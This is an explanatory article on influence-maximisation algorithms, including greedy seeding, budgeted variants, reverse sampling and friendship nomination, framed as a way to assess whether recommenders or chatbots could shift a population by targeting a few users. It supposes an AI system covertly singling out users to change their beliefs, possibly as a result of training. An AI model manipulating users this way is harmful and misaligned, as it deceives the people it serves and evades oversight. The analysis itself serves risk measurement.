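# Could an AI system shift a whole population by targeting a few users? Influence maximisation as a model of the risk, and how to measure it

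## What is influence maximisation, and what would it mean for an AI system to seed a population?

Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a small number of people in a social network so that a product, habit or belief they adopt spreads to as many others as possible. It began as a question in marketing, and computer scientists have worked on it since 2001. It is relevant to AI because recommenders, which select or rank what each user sees in a feed, and assistants, such as chatbots that users converse with, now interact individually with a large part of the world's population. If such a system changed what a few people believe or do, and those people influenced their friends, it could affect many more people than those few.

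### Networks, seeds and cascades

In this literature, a social network is a set of people and the links between them. A link can represent friendship, following someone on a platform, or one person's habit of listening to another. It can also run one way, as when fans follow a singer who doesn't follow them back.

A seed is a person whom somebody targets first, in the hope that others will follow. The budget is usually a limit on the number of seeds. But some people can cost more to seed than others (a film star's endorsement costs more than a student's), so *On Budgeted Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (Nguyen and Zheng, 2012) gives each person a cost and caps the total. A cascade is the chain of adoptions that starts from the seeds. Its spread, written σ(S) for a seed set S, is the expected number of people who have adopted when the cascade ends, including the seeds.

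The definition says "expected" because the same seeds can set off a large cascade on one occasion and none on another. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) illustrates this with two simulations on one network, in which every user reshares with the same fixed probability. By chance alone, one cascade reaches far more people than the other, and in a different part of the network.

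### From viral marketing to an optimisation problem

Firms that used direct marketing decided whom to send an offer by estimating the profit from each customer alone. Domingos and Richardson saw this as a weakness, and in *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001) they added a customer's network value, which is the expected profit from the other people she may influence to buy, the people those may influence, and so on. Their stock example was the email service Hotmail, which put a line of advertising in every message its users sent and grew from nothing to 12 million users in 18 months.

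Domingos and Richardson tested the idea on data from EachMovie, a film recommendation site that had gathered 2.8 million ratings from 72,916 users. Such sites predict a person's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar taste, so one user's rating can change what the site recommends to a stranger. Domingos and Richardson treated this influence as the link between users in the network. They then calculated the network value of 9,585 active users for the film *Space Jam*. A value of 20 means that marketing to one person brings in as much as free marketing to 20 more. A few users had very high values, while most had low ones.

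They then used the model to compare campaigns, without running any of them. Offering the promotion to everybody lost money in every scenario, while taking network value into account when choosing people produced profits that ordinary direct marketing missed. They had to assume how strongly an offer moves a person, so they tried a range of values. The model had little information about each film beyond its genre, and its predictions of who would see which film had a correlation of only 0.18 with what people did. They already suggested using the method beyond marketing, to promote "any type of social change" whose network of influence could be mined from data.

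Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), removed the prices and profits, leaving an optimisation problem. Given a network, a rule for how adoption passes along its links, and a number k, the task is to find the k people who together produce the largest spread. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for finding the exact best set in every large network, but a simple greedy method comes provably close.

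### A cascade worked by hand

How far adoption spreads depends on the rule by which it passes from one person to the next. The most common rule is the independent cascade model.

1. The seeds adopt at the start, and nobody else has adopted yet.
2. Each person who has just adopted gets one chance to convert each contact who has not. The attempt succeeds with a fixed activation probability, written p, whatever has happened before.
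3. Those who convert get the same single chance with their own contacts in the next step. Nobody tries the same contact twice, and nobody gives up what they have adopted.
4. The cascade ends when a step produces no new adopters.

In an example network of six people, Ana knows Ben and Cleo, Ben and Cleo both know Dev, Dev also knows Ema, and Ema knows Finn. Influence can run either way along each link, and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/2. The budget is one seed, and the seed is Dev.

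In the first step, Dev tries to convert Ben, Cleo and Ema. Suppose Ben and Ema adopt and Cleo does not. In the second step, Ben converts Ana, while Ema tries Finn and fails. Ana's only remaining contact is Cleo, and in the third step that attempt fails too. With no attempts left, the cascade ends with four adopters, Dev, Ben, Ema and Ana. Cleo has heard from two friends, but under this model the second attempt was no more likely to succeed than the first. Behaviour that spreads only when several people reinforce it involves a different kind of contagion. Other coin tosses would have given different results, and one time in eight Dev converts nobody.

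Calculating the spread means averaging over all the ways the coins can fall. Two facts make this easier. First, the spread equals the sum of each person's probability of adopting, as *Exact Greedy Influence Maximization in Linear Time on Bounded-Treewidth Graphs* (2026) notes. Second, Kempe and colleagues showed that tossing the coins for all the links in advance gives the same result, with a person adopting exactly when an unbroken path of successful links leads to them from a seed.

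With Dev as the seed, Ema adopts with probability ½, and Finn, who needs two links in a row to succeed, with probability ¼. Ana can be reached by two separate two-link paths, each of which succeeds with probability ¼, so she adopts with probability 1 − ¾ × ¾, or about 0.44. Ben can adopt directly from Dev or through Cleo and Ana, so his probability is 1 − ½ × ⅞, or about 0.56, and Cleo's is the same. Adding these to Dev's own 1 gives a spread of 3.31. The table gives the spread for some other seed sets, calculated the same way and rounded to two decimal places.

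| Seeds | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Ema | Finn | Spread σ(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2.89 |
| Dev | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.31 |
| Dev and Finn | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 4.31 |
| Ana and Ema | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.50 | 4.53 |

Dev is the best single seed of the six, but the best pair is Ana and Ema, and no pair that includes Dev scores above 4.31. Seeds reach some of the same people, so picking those with the most individual influence can give a poor set.

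The other standard rule is the linear threshold model. Each person gives every contact a weight, and these weights add up to at most 1. Each person also has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and adopts as soon as the combined weight of the contacts who have adopted reaches it.

### What recommenders and assistants control

The marketer in these models has one lever, the choice of seeds. An AI system that serves a population has others.

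A recommender decides which items a user sees, in what order and how often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes the platform's control over recommendations as nearly complete, whereas in search the user's query narrows the choice. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click on, watch, like or share each one. The system therefore holds a long record of what each person has responded to. Where users follow one another, it also has data on many of the links between them, but it can recommend posts from outside those links too. According to X's published description of its "For You" feed (X, 2026), the feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform, and a single model ranks them all.

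A recommender also affects what happens after the seeding, because a friend's post can persuade only the people whose feeds show it. Narayanan simulated a platform that makes users somewhat less likely to see a certain post. A 10% cut in that likelihood hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. The exact figures are specific to the simulation, but the operator of a feed can clearly raise or lower the activation probabilities that a marketer has to accept as given. Domingos and Richardson had already found that inactive users dampened the cascades they studied, and suggested that a merchant could alter the recommender to link people only to active users.

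An assistant has narrower but more intimate control, over the words of its replies, including which facts to mention, which option to put first, and how warmly to agree. Users mostly decide how often it gets to exercise that control, but the occasions are growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. The assistant has access to what the user has typed or uploaded and whatever the product stores from earlier conversations, which may include worries and plans that no feed would pick up. It has no list of the user's friends unless the user describes them or gives it access to messages or contacts.

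### Two routes to a changed population

Suppose that after some months with such a system, a population has shifted towards, for example, a product or a political opinion. This could have happened in either of two ways.

On the seeded route, the system changes a few people and they change others. Most of the people who end up changed were never targeted by the system, and some may never have used it. On the mass route, the system changes very many people directly, each perhaps only slightly, and nobody needs to pass anything on. Traditional broadcasting works this way. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly distinguishes popular posts from viral ones, because a politician's post can get more shares than a viral post while barely spreading beyond the politician's own followers.

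An assistant with a very large user base could change many minds without seeding. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. If it changed the minds of one in a thousand of them, that would be 1.2 million people. A seeding campaign that converted 10,000 people would match that only if each of them brought in another 119 on average. So a large shift in opinion among a system's users is not in itself a sign of seeding. Seeding would matter most to someone who can reach only a few people, wants the effort to go unnoticed, or is targeting people who do not use the system.

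In practice, a system can influence some people directly and others through them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model of opinions on a platform where a recommender addresses everyone, but some users decline its suggestions. Their opinions can still move, because their neighbours follow the suggestions and then influence them. This is a spillover effect, meaning a change in some people that comes from the system's influence on others. There are no seeds in the strict sense, because the system singled nobody out. Evidence of spillover would therefore not be enough to establish that a system had seeded anyone.

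### The risk as a chain of factors

For the seeded route to shift a population, several things have to be true together, and a rough formula shows how they combine:

people changed ≈ n × d × (1 + m)

Let n be the number of people the system targets. The direct effect, d, is how much the system increases a targeted person's probability of adopting. The seed multiplier, m, is the average number of further adopters that each converted seed generates. Then n × d is the expected number of targeted people who change, and n × d × m is the expected number of others who change because of them.

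The first factor covers which people the system singles out as well as how many, because the choice of people also affects the multiplier. In the network of six, Dev brings in an average of 2.31 others as the only seed, while Finn brings in 1.14. An operator could order the system to single people out, or an outsider could exploit it to do so, but this could also arise without a plan if training rewarded the system for results that are easiest to get through certain users.

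The textbook problem leaves out the second factor because it assumes that each unit of budget is certain to convert a seed. Kempe and colleagues called this "a highly simplified view" and also analysed a version in which spending only raises a person's probability of adopting, with diminishing returns. That version fits a feed or a chatbot better, since neither can force anyone to believe something. If a system raised Dev's probability by five percentage points, the expected gain across all six people would be 0.05 × 3.31, or about 0.17 adopters. The gain depends on the increase in probability rather than its final level, so targeting a person whose friends were about to convert them anyway adds little.

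Whether a few targets are enough depends on the third factor, the multiplier. If a system targets 1,000 people in a city of a million, raises each one's probability of adopting by five percentage points, and has a multiplier of 2, it converts 50 people, who bring in 100 more. Together they make up 0.015% of the city. To move 1% of the city with the same targets and direct effect, the system would need a multiplier of 199. With a multiplier of 2, it would need to target nearly 67,000 people, which is approaching the mass route.

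## How are the best seeds chosen under a budget when the network is known?

Suppose a campaign has a budget for two seeds and has three candidates. A would reach six people, B five and C three. Four of B's five are also among A's six, while A would reach none of C's three. Seeding the two with the widest reach, A and B, reaches only seven people. The greedy method also takes A first, but then takes whoever adds the most new people. It chooses C, who adds three people to B's one, and so reaches nine in total.

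Kempe and colleagues measured how much spread is lost by ignoring overlap, using simulations on a real network of 10,748 physicists in which a link means that two people wrote a paper together. Under the linear threshold model, greedy choice produced about 18% more spread than picking the physicists with the most links, and over 40% more than picking those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. They attributed the difference to clustering: many of the best-connected physicists are close to one another, so seeding all of them is wasteful. Counting links was still a fair shortcut under that model. Under the independent cascade model with an activation probability of 10%, it gained almost nothing after its first pick, because the best-connected physicist was likely to convert the other well-connected ones anyway. With more than 12 seeds, even random picks produced more spread than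 choosing by links or by distance.

All these calculations assume that the planner has complete information, meaning every link in the network and the activation probability on each.

### Why the exact best set is hard to find

Greedy choice can miss the best set. In the previous section's six-person network, it picks Dev first and so misses the best pair, Ana and Ema. Comparing every possible set would avoid such mistakes, but a network of only 1,000 people has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

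Kempe and colleagues proved that no efficient shortcut can work for every network unless one also exists for set cover, a classic hard problem. An example of set cover is to take a pile of mailing lists and decide whether some k of them, between them, include all n people in a town. Any such puzzle converts into a seeding problem:

1. Make one node for each mailing list and one for each person in the town.
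2. Draw a one-way link from each list to every person on it, with an activation probability of 1.
3. Ask whether k seeds can produce a spread of n + k.

No link leads into a mailing list, so a list can become active only as a seed. A spread of n + k therefore requires all k seeds to be lists and each of the n people to be on at least one of them, which is a solution to the puzzle. An efficient method for finding the best seeds would solve set cover efficiently, and with it every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Nothing in this construction happens by chance, so overlap alone makes the problem hard.

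Calculating the exact spread of even a single seed set is also hard, because influence spreads by chance. Nguyen and Zheng proved that this calculation is #P-complete even in networks where influence can never travel in a loop, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Researchers therefore estimate the spread by simulation. Kempe and colleagues simulated 10,000 cascades for every seed set they evaluated.

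### Why spread has diminishing returns

The greedy method comes with a guarantee because spread is submodular: a seed adds no more to a larger seed set than to a smaller one inside it. Formally, if every member of S also belongs to T, and v is a person outside T, then

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T)

In the six-person network, Finn has a spread of 2.14 as the only seed. If Dev is already a seed, adding Finn raises the spread by only 1, from 3.31 to 4.31.

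This is awkward to prove by following a cascade step by step, because each attempt to influence someone depends on who has already adopted. Kempe and colleagues avoided the problem by tossing all the coins in advance, as in the previous section's worked example.

1. Toss the coin for every link, and call a link live if the attempt along it would succeed.
2. Chance now plays no further part. Each seed reaches a definite group, namely everyone at the end of an unbroken path of live links. A seed set reaches everyone who is in at least one of its members' groups.
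3. Adding v to S gains the people in v's group whom S does not already reach. T reaches everyone that S reaches and perhaps others, so adding v to T cannot gain more. The inequality therefore holds for this particular result of the coin tosses.
4. The spread σ is the average over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An inequality that holds for every one of them also holds for their average.

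The proof reduces seeding to the puzzle about A, B and C, repeated over many networks of live links and averaged. It also covers a campaign that values some people more than others, such as one that cares mostly about undecided voters. Each person is then given a weight instead of counting as one.

For the linear threshold model, Kempe and colleagues needed a different random process, because diminishing returns can fail once everyone's threshold is fixed. They let each person pick at most one contact to follow, with a probability equal to that contact's weight, and showed that this produces the same distribution of adopters as the original model. But in a model where everyone adopts only when a fixed share of their contacts has done so, such as half, no efficient method can guarantee any meaningful fraction of the best spread unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has an efficient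 solution. The guarantee for greedy choice therefore depends on the assumption that influence has diminishing returns.

### Why greedy choice reaches 63% of the best possible spread

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the guarantee in 1978 for every submodular function that never decreases as the set grows. Let O be the best set of k seeds, and let S be the seeds the greedy method has chosen so far.

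1. Adding all of O to S would give a spread of at least σ(O), since extra seeds never reduce the spread. The joint gain is therefore at least σ(O) − σ(S).
2. Because of diminishing returns, the members of O would gain at least as much in total if each were added to S separately.
3. There are at most k of them, so at least one would gain (σ(O) − σ(S))/k or more. The greedy method takes the person with the largest gain, so its next pick does at least as well.
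4. Each pick thus closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to σ(O). After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of σ(O), which is always less than 1/e, or about 0.37.

The greedy set therefore has a spread of at least (1 − 1/e) × σ(O), or about 63% of the best possible. For small budgets, the same calculation gives a higher minimum, 75% for two seeds and 65% for ten. Greedy selection can exceed these minimums, and its pair in the six-person network reaches 95% of the best spread. Estimating the spread by simulation lowers the guarantee slightly to 1 − 1/e − ε, but the planner can make ε as small as they like by running more simulations.

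As Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues note in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (2012), no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible spread for every network unless P = NP. That limit applies to networks with one-way links. According to Seddighin's *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026), Khanna and Lucier showed that a better guarantee is possible when all links are undirected.

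Diminishing returns also save computing time. The gain from adding a person can only shrink as the seed set grows, so the algorithm doesn't need to re-evaluate anyone whose gain in an earlier round was below the best gain found in the current round. Kempe and colleagues describe this method, known as CELF, in the 2015 journal version of their paper. Nguyen and Zheng report that it selected seeds up to 700 times faster in its inventors' experiments.

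### When some seeds cost more than others

So far every seed has used the same amount of the budget, but some people take more of it to seed than others. For a recommender that tries to change somebody's mind, that amount might be the number of places it uses in the person's feed, since each place could have carried something more profitable.

When people cost different amounts to target, picking the person who adds the most spread is no longer reliable. With a budget of 100, this rule would choose one person who costs 100 and reaches 100 over a hundred people who each cost 1 and reach 2, though together they might reach 200. Picking whoever adds the most spread per unit of cost avoids this mistake but can fail much more badly in other cases.

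Choosing the candidate with the highest ratio of spread to cost at each step does not, on its own, guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible spread. Suppose the budget is 100 and there are two candidates. The first costs 1 and has a spread of 2, so its ratio is 2. The second costs 100 and has a spread of 100, so its ratio is 1. The method takes the first candidate, which leaves 99, too little for the second. The campaign ends with a spread of 2 when it could have had 100. If the budget and the second candidate's cost and spread were all ten times as large, the campaign would still end with 2 when it could have had 1,000.

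Nguyen and Zheng repair the ratio method by also finding the single person within the budget who has the largest spread, then keeping whichever result is better. In the example, that is the best single seed, with a spread of 100. They give the repaired method a guarantee of at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible spread.

A simpler argument shows why the repaired method has any guarantee. Let z be the first member of the best set that the ratio method rejects because too little money is left. The seeds chosen by then, together with z, would cost more than the budget. The argument for equal costs still applies if we count money spent instead of seeds chosen, so this larger set has at least 63% of the best set's spread. Because of diminishing returns, its spread is at most that of the chosen seeds plus that of z alone. At least one of these two spreads must therefore be half of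 63%, or about 32%, of the best set's spread or more, and the repaired method does at least as well as either.

The 39% figure comes from Khuller, Moss and Naor, whose algorithm the repair adapts. Later work cited it widely, although their proof contained an error. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gave a correct proof and raised the guarantee to 40.5%. Feldman, Nutov and Shoham proved that the method always reaches at least 42.7%, and *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai, 2021) constructed a case in which it reaches no more than 42.95%, so the exact worst case is now almost settled.

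Partial enumeration recovers the full 63% guarantee. The planner tries every group of up to three people as a starting point, extends each by the ratio method, and keeps the best result. One of these starts contains the most valuable members of the best set, so the method can no longer exclude them by spending the budget on someone cheap. The number of spread evaluations grows with the fifth power of the population. Kulik and colleagues proved that starting from pairs is enough, which lowers this to the fourth power, but a million people would still require on the order of 10²⁴ evaluations.

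Some methods compromise between these extremes. *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (Yaroslavtsev, Zhou and Avdiukhin, 2019) gives one that guarantees half of the best spread. At each step of the ratio method, it checks the spread from the seeds chosen so far plus the best single addition that still fits the budget. A slower variant by Feldman and colleagues comes close to 63%. The table compares the methods for a population of n people.

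| Method for unequal costs | Guaranteed share of the best spread | Spread evaluations grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio method alone | none | n² |
| Better of the ratio method and the best single seed | 42.7% | n² |
| Ratio method with the best single addition at each step | 50% | n² or less |
| Feldman and colleagues' variant | 61.7% | n³ |
| Ratio method from every pair | 63.2% | n⁴ |
| Ratio method from every group of three | 63.2% | n⁵ |

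These guarantees cover the worst case, which arises only when one person costs a large part of the budget. If nobody costs more than 1% of it, the ratio method has spent at least 99% of the money before it turns away any member of the best set. A lemma in the paper by Tang and colleagues then guarantees 62.8% of the best possible result with no repair. This would apply to a platform that seeded thousands of ordinary users, but not to an advertiser choosing among a few celebrities. Tang and colleagues also show how to calculate, for a particular network, an upper limit on what any seed set could achieve. In their tests on viral marketing, comparing the chosen seeds with this limit typically proved that they were much closer to the best than the general guarantee does.

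### Sampling the network backwards

The greedy method picks only a few seeds, but for each pick it compares many candidates, and every comparison requires simulated cascades. For n people, m links and k seeds, the work grows at least in proportion to m × n × k. This is too much computation for a platform with millions of users, so for about a decade researchers relied on faster rules of thumb, most of which had no guarantee.

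Borgs and colleagues found a way round this by reversing the search. Their algorithm picks a random person and works out who could have converted them, instead of simulating whom each possible seed would convert. They compare the method to polling.

1. Pick a person at random from the whole network.
2. Trace influence backwards from that person. For each link that leads to them, toss a coin with that link's activation probability, and follow the link back if it succeeds. Do the same for everyone the search finds, until no live links remain.
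3. Record everyone found, including the person at the start. Seeding any one of them would have converted that person.
4. Repeat many times to collect a large number of such sets.
5. Choose the person who appears in the most sets, discard those sets, and repeat until there are k seeds.

In the six-person network, suppose Finn is picked at random. The coins for the links from Ema to Finn and from Dev to Ema succeed, but the coins for the links from Ben and Cleo to Dev fail. The recorded set is Finn, Ema and Dev.

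The method works because the chance that a random set contains at least one member of S is exactly σ(S)/n. Once the coins for all the links are fixed, the seeds in S reach a certain number of people, and the chance that the randomly picked person is one of them is that number divided by n. The average of that number over all the coin flips is σ(S). Dev, with a spread of 3.31 in a network of six, would therefore appear in about 55% of the sets, and Ana, with 2.89, in about 48%. Discarding the sets that a chosen seed already covers avoids counting the same people twice, since those sets stand for people the campaign already reaches.

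Much of the reduction in computing time comes from collecting the sets once and using them to judge every candidate in every round. The algorithm also adjusts the amount of sampling to the network. Backward searches run long only where some people have great influence, and a small sample is enough to reveal that influence. Where nobody has much influence, the algorithm needs more samples, but each search is short. Borgs and colleagues proved that their algorithm achieves the greedy guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε in time proportional to (m + n) × k, apart from a logarithmic factor and one that depends on ε. It succeeds with probability 3/5, but failures can be detected, so repeating it can make success as likely as the user wants.

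The conference version of their paper claimed a running time without the factor k. A revised version added the factor, but the 2015 article by Kempe and colleagues still gives the earlier running time. The factor is needed because there are roughly nᵏ possible seed sets, and the greedy method could choose any of them. The samples therefore have to be accurate for all of these sets at once, which takes about k times as many samples as judging a single set.

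### The near-linear algorithms of 2026

In September 2026 two papers removed this factor. Seddighin first showed why the simplest idea, sampling k times less, fails. His counterexample is a network with one large ring of people, many small rings and some isolated individuals. Every attempt at influence succeeds, so the best plan puts one seed in each ring. But any backward search that starts in the large ring goes all the way round it, and a few of these searches use up the time allowed. The algorithm therefore finds only a few of the small rings and has to guess where the others are. The spread it achieves, as a share of the best possible, falls roughly as k to the power −¼, so with 10,000 seeds it is on the order of a tenth.

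His own algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it collects a modest number of sets and picks seeds greedily until the next pick would gain less than half as much as the phase's first pick. The old sets then provide little information about the people still unreached, so the algorithm discards them and collects new ones, using only sets that the seeds so far do not cover. A cap on the length of each search limits the computation. The number of phases grows only with powers of logarithms, which keeps the total computation close to linear in the size of the network.

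*Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (Zhang, 2026) reaches the same goal by choosing a few seeds at random before the backward searches begin. These seeds take up at most a fraction ε/3 of the k places, and the draw favours people with many incoming links. They stay in the final seed set whatever else is chosen, so a backward search can stop as soon as it meets one, since that sample is already covered. Searches through heavily connected people would otherwise take the longest, and they are also the most likely to meet one of these seeds early. The number of samples still grows with k, but the average time per search falls by about the same factor, so the total time stays roughly constant. The random seeds may add little influence themselves, but they take up so few places that the guarantee drops by no more than ε.

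The speedup matters for large campaigns. For a network with a million people and 100 million links and a budget of 1,000 seeds, m × n × k is 10¹⁷, (m + n) × k is about 10¹¹, and m + n is about 10⁸. These products show only how the work grows, because the actual running times also include constants, logarithms and a factor for precision. The precision factor is larger in Zhang's bound than in the older ones, by 1/ε, so the new bound improves on them only with more than about 1/ε seeds, or ten if ε is 0.1. Zhang's result also assumes that every seed costs the same and that anybody can be one.

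Seddighin and Zhang worked independently. Seddighin had sent a draft to other researchers in June, and Zhang credits him with the first such algorithm. Seddighin developed his proofs without AI and used it only to polish the text. Zhang developed the algorithm and proofs in exchanges with GPT-6 Astra ultra, an OpenAI model, and then verified them. Seddighin writes that it is unclear whether the model was trained on his ideas or produced them independently.

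### What this means for a platform that holds the graph

Computation would therefore not stop a platform from choosing good seeds. Borgs and colleagues proved that any algorithm with a fixed guarantee needs time at least proportional to the size of the network, and the algorithms of 2026 match that limit up to logarithmic and precision factors. The time needed to choose a near-optimal set of seeds thus grows little faster than the time needed to read the list of links. Even before 2026, the factor k in the running time mattered little to anyone who wanted only a few dozen seeds, and according to Seddighin, implementations of reverse sampling already performed well on real networks.

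The algorithm of Borgs and colleagues also doesn't need access to the whole network. It only has to draw users at random and follow the links of users it has already found, so an outside researcher or a hostile group could run it too if a platform's public pages or data interface allowed those two operations.

The activation probability on each link is harder to obtain, because a list of who follows whom does not contain it. A platform would have to estimate it from earlier cascades or learn it over repeated campaigns. If the estimates are wrong, the algorithm's seeds are near-optimal only for the estimated network and may spread less well in the real one. The guarantee is also relative to the best that any k seeds could do. If the best possible thousand seeds would convert only a few hundred others, no algorithm could convert more with a thousand seeds.

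## Can good seeds be found without a map of the network?

The methods in the previous section need a complete list of links and an activation probability for each. Few planners have both. A village health programme may know roughly how often neighbours persuade one another, but not who is friends with whom. A feed platform has the links but not the probabilities, and someone starting a campaign in an unfamiliar town has neither. A planner who lacks the links can ask people about them, watch trial cascades, or work with broad groups of people. One who lacks only the probabilities can learn them by running campaigns.

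### Asking people to name a friend

Friendship nomination takes the least effort of these methods. The planner picks people at random, asks each to name a friend, and seeds the friends. On average, the friends have more contacts than the people who named them, because 50 people can name somebody with 50 friends, while only one can name somebody with a single friend. The sociologist Scott Feld described this effect, known as the friendship paradox, in 1991.

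*Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion* (Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld, 2021) gives a short proof for networks whose links run both ways. Suppose there are N people and m links, everyone has at least one friend, and person i has Dᵢ friends.

1. The planner picks person i with probability 1/N, and i names any particular friend j with probability 1/Dᵢ. Since j has Dⱼ friends, this route adds Dⱼ/(N × Dᵢ) to the expected number of friends of the person named.
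2. The same link can also lead from j to i. In total it adds (Dⱼ/Dᵢ + Dᵢ/Dⱼ)/N.
3. A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and is exactly 2 only when the number is 1. Each link therefore adds at least 2/N, and more if the two friends differ in how many friends they have.
4. Over all m links, the total is at least 2m/N, which is the average number of friends in the network.

The effect is largest in a star, such as a shopkeeper with five customers who are friends with her but not with one another. The chance of choosing the shopkeeper is one in six with a random pick and five in six with nomination, so nomination raises the average number of friends of the person chosen from 1.67 to 4.33. With an activation probability of ½, the shopkeeper has a spread of 3.5 and each customer has a spread of 2.5, so nomination raises the expected spread from 2.67 to 3.33. In the six-person network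 of Ana, Ben and the others, where nobody has more than three friends, nomination only raises the average number of friends from 2 to 2.17.

A variant is to consider all the friends of each person picked and seed each friend with the same fixed probability. The expected number of friends per seed is then the average number of friends in the network plus the variance divided by that average, which is 3 in the star. Which version finds better-connected people depends on who is linked to whom. In data from 75 Indian villages, Kumar and colleagues found that naming one friend mostly worked better for links between households, while the variant mostly worked better for links between individuals. In some large online networks, including Twitter, a named friend had up to 100 times the average number of links.

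However, more contacts do not always mean more spread, and nomination has no general guarantee. Suppose that 1,000 people out of a million form one connected group, everyone else belongs to a separate pair of friends, and every attempt at influence succeeds. The best seed reaches 1,000 people. But a named friend always belongs to the same connected group as the person who named them, so nomination finds the large group only one time in 1,000. Its expected spread is about 3 people, no better than a random pick.

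Well-connected people may also talk less to each contact, or persuade fewer of them. *Can Friends Seed More Buzz and Adoption?* (Kumar and Sudhir, 2019) allowed for this by letting the chance of passing on news depend on a household's number of contacts. The study fitted its model to data on the take-up of microfinance in 43 Indian villages, then simulated other ways of seeding. Nomination produced 15–24% more adoption than random seeding. Using the full map to pick the best-connected households produced close to 44% more than random seeding, so nomination captured at most about half the benefit of a map.

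Another problem is that well-connected people's contacts can overlap. In the theory and simulations in *The Influence “Paradox”*, targeting well-connected people works less well when they are clustered together, especially for behaviour that needs reinforcement from several contacts. Field results have also been mixed, although Airoldi and Christakis (2024) conclude that nomination can increase the adoption of beneficial programmes without targeting more people.

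A planner who can find out how many contacts each friend has can improve on plain nomination by seeding the best-connected friend. *Influence maximization under limited network information* (Ou, Buskens and colleagues, 2022) simulated this method with a threshold model. In networks where a few people have very many links, the method produced more spread than plain nomination, even when plain nomination had 50% more seeds.

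### Watching trial cascades

A planner can pay for more information than one name from each person. In *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues (2019) studied how much a planner needs to buy, using two kinds of query. An edge query reveals one link of one person, such as the third name in their list of contacts. A spread query seeds one person and records everyone who has adopted when the cascade ends, but not who converted whom. A shop could run one by giving somebody a traceable coupon to pass on.

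With spread queries, the planner chooses k seeds as follows.

1. Seed a random person and record everyone who adopts. Repeat this to collect a batch of trial cascades.
2. Choose the person who appears in the most cascades as the first seed for the real campaign.
3. Collect a new batch and discard every cascade that contains a seed already chosen.
4. Choose the person who appears in the most remaining cascades, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are k seeds.

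This resembles the backward sampling of Borgs and colleagues, except that the planner observes real influence spreading forwards. If every link carries influence equally well in both directions, the chance that Finn's cascade reaches Dev equals the chance that Dev's reaches Finn. The share of random trial cascades that contain Dev is therefore σ(Dev)/n, the same as for the backward samples. In the shopkeeper's star, the shopkeeper appears in 58% of the cascades and each customer in 42%, even though most trials start with a customer.

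The number of trials needed grows roughly with k². The planner can ignore anyone who would add fewer than εn/k people, where ε is a small fraction that the planner chooses, because even k such people would add fewer than εn in total. Anyone worth finding therefore appears in at least ε/k of the cascades. It takes about k/ε cascades to see such a person once, and about 1/ε² times as many to estimate their gain accurately, with a logarithmic factor to cover all the candidates at once. Each of the k seeds needs its own batch of cascades, which multiplies the total by another k and gives k². The number of trials grows only logarithmically with the size of the population.

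If O is the best set of k seeds, the chosen seeds have an expected spread of at least

(1 − 1/e) × σ(O) − εn

This is the greedy guarantee minus up to εn people. In a population of a million with ε = 0.01, that loss can be as large as 10,000 people, so the guaranteed reach is above zero only if the best seeds would reach more than about 15,800.

The constants in the proof are also too large for practical use. The proof calls for 81k² × ln(6nk/ε)/ε³ trials, which is about 138 million for ten seeds (k) among 41,536 people (n) with ε = 0.1. But in simulations on a University of Pennsylvania Facebook network of that size, with an activation probability of 1%, Eckles and colleagues needed only about 200 trial cascades to match greedy choice with the full map. They also compared the profit from using two, four and ten seeds, assuming that a seed costs 10 units, a trial costs 1 and each adopter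 brings in 0.1. The most profitable of these plans used four seeds and 44 trials. Where seeds are cheap, it may be better to spend the money on a few extra random seeds than on any trials.

### Why a stronger guarantee needs far more queries

The guarantee allows for a loss of εn people because so few trials can miss a small group in which influence spreads easily. Suppose 100 people out of a million form a tightly linked group in which every attempt succeeds, and everyone else is isolated. The best single seed reaches 100 people. A random trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting inside the group, so even 1,000 trials miss it about 90% of the time. A planner who has missed it can only guess, and will almost certainly reach only one person. The weaker guarantee allows for this failure because 100 people are only 0.01% of the population.

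Eckles and colleagues proved that, on networks of this kind, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible spread unless the number of spread queries grows at least in proportion to the population.

Edge queries let the planner simulate cascades without seeding anyone. The planner picks some starting people at random, asks each to reveal each of their links with probability p, and repeats this with everyone those links lead to. After several simulations, the best candidates are those who share a connected cluster with the most starting people. The planner can stop exploring a cluster once it is large, because a few random seeds would probably include someone in it anyway.

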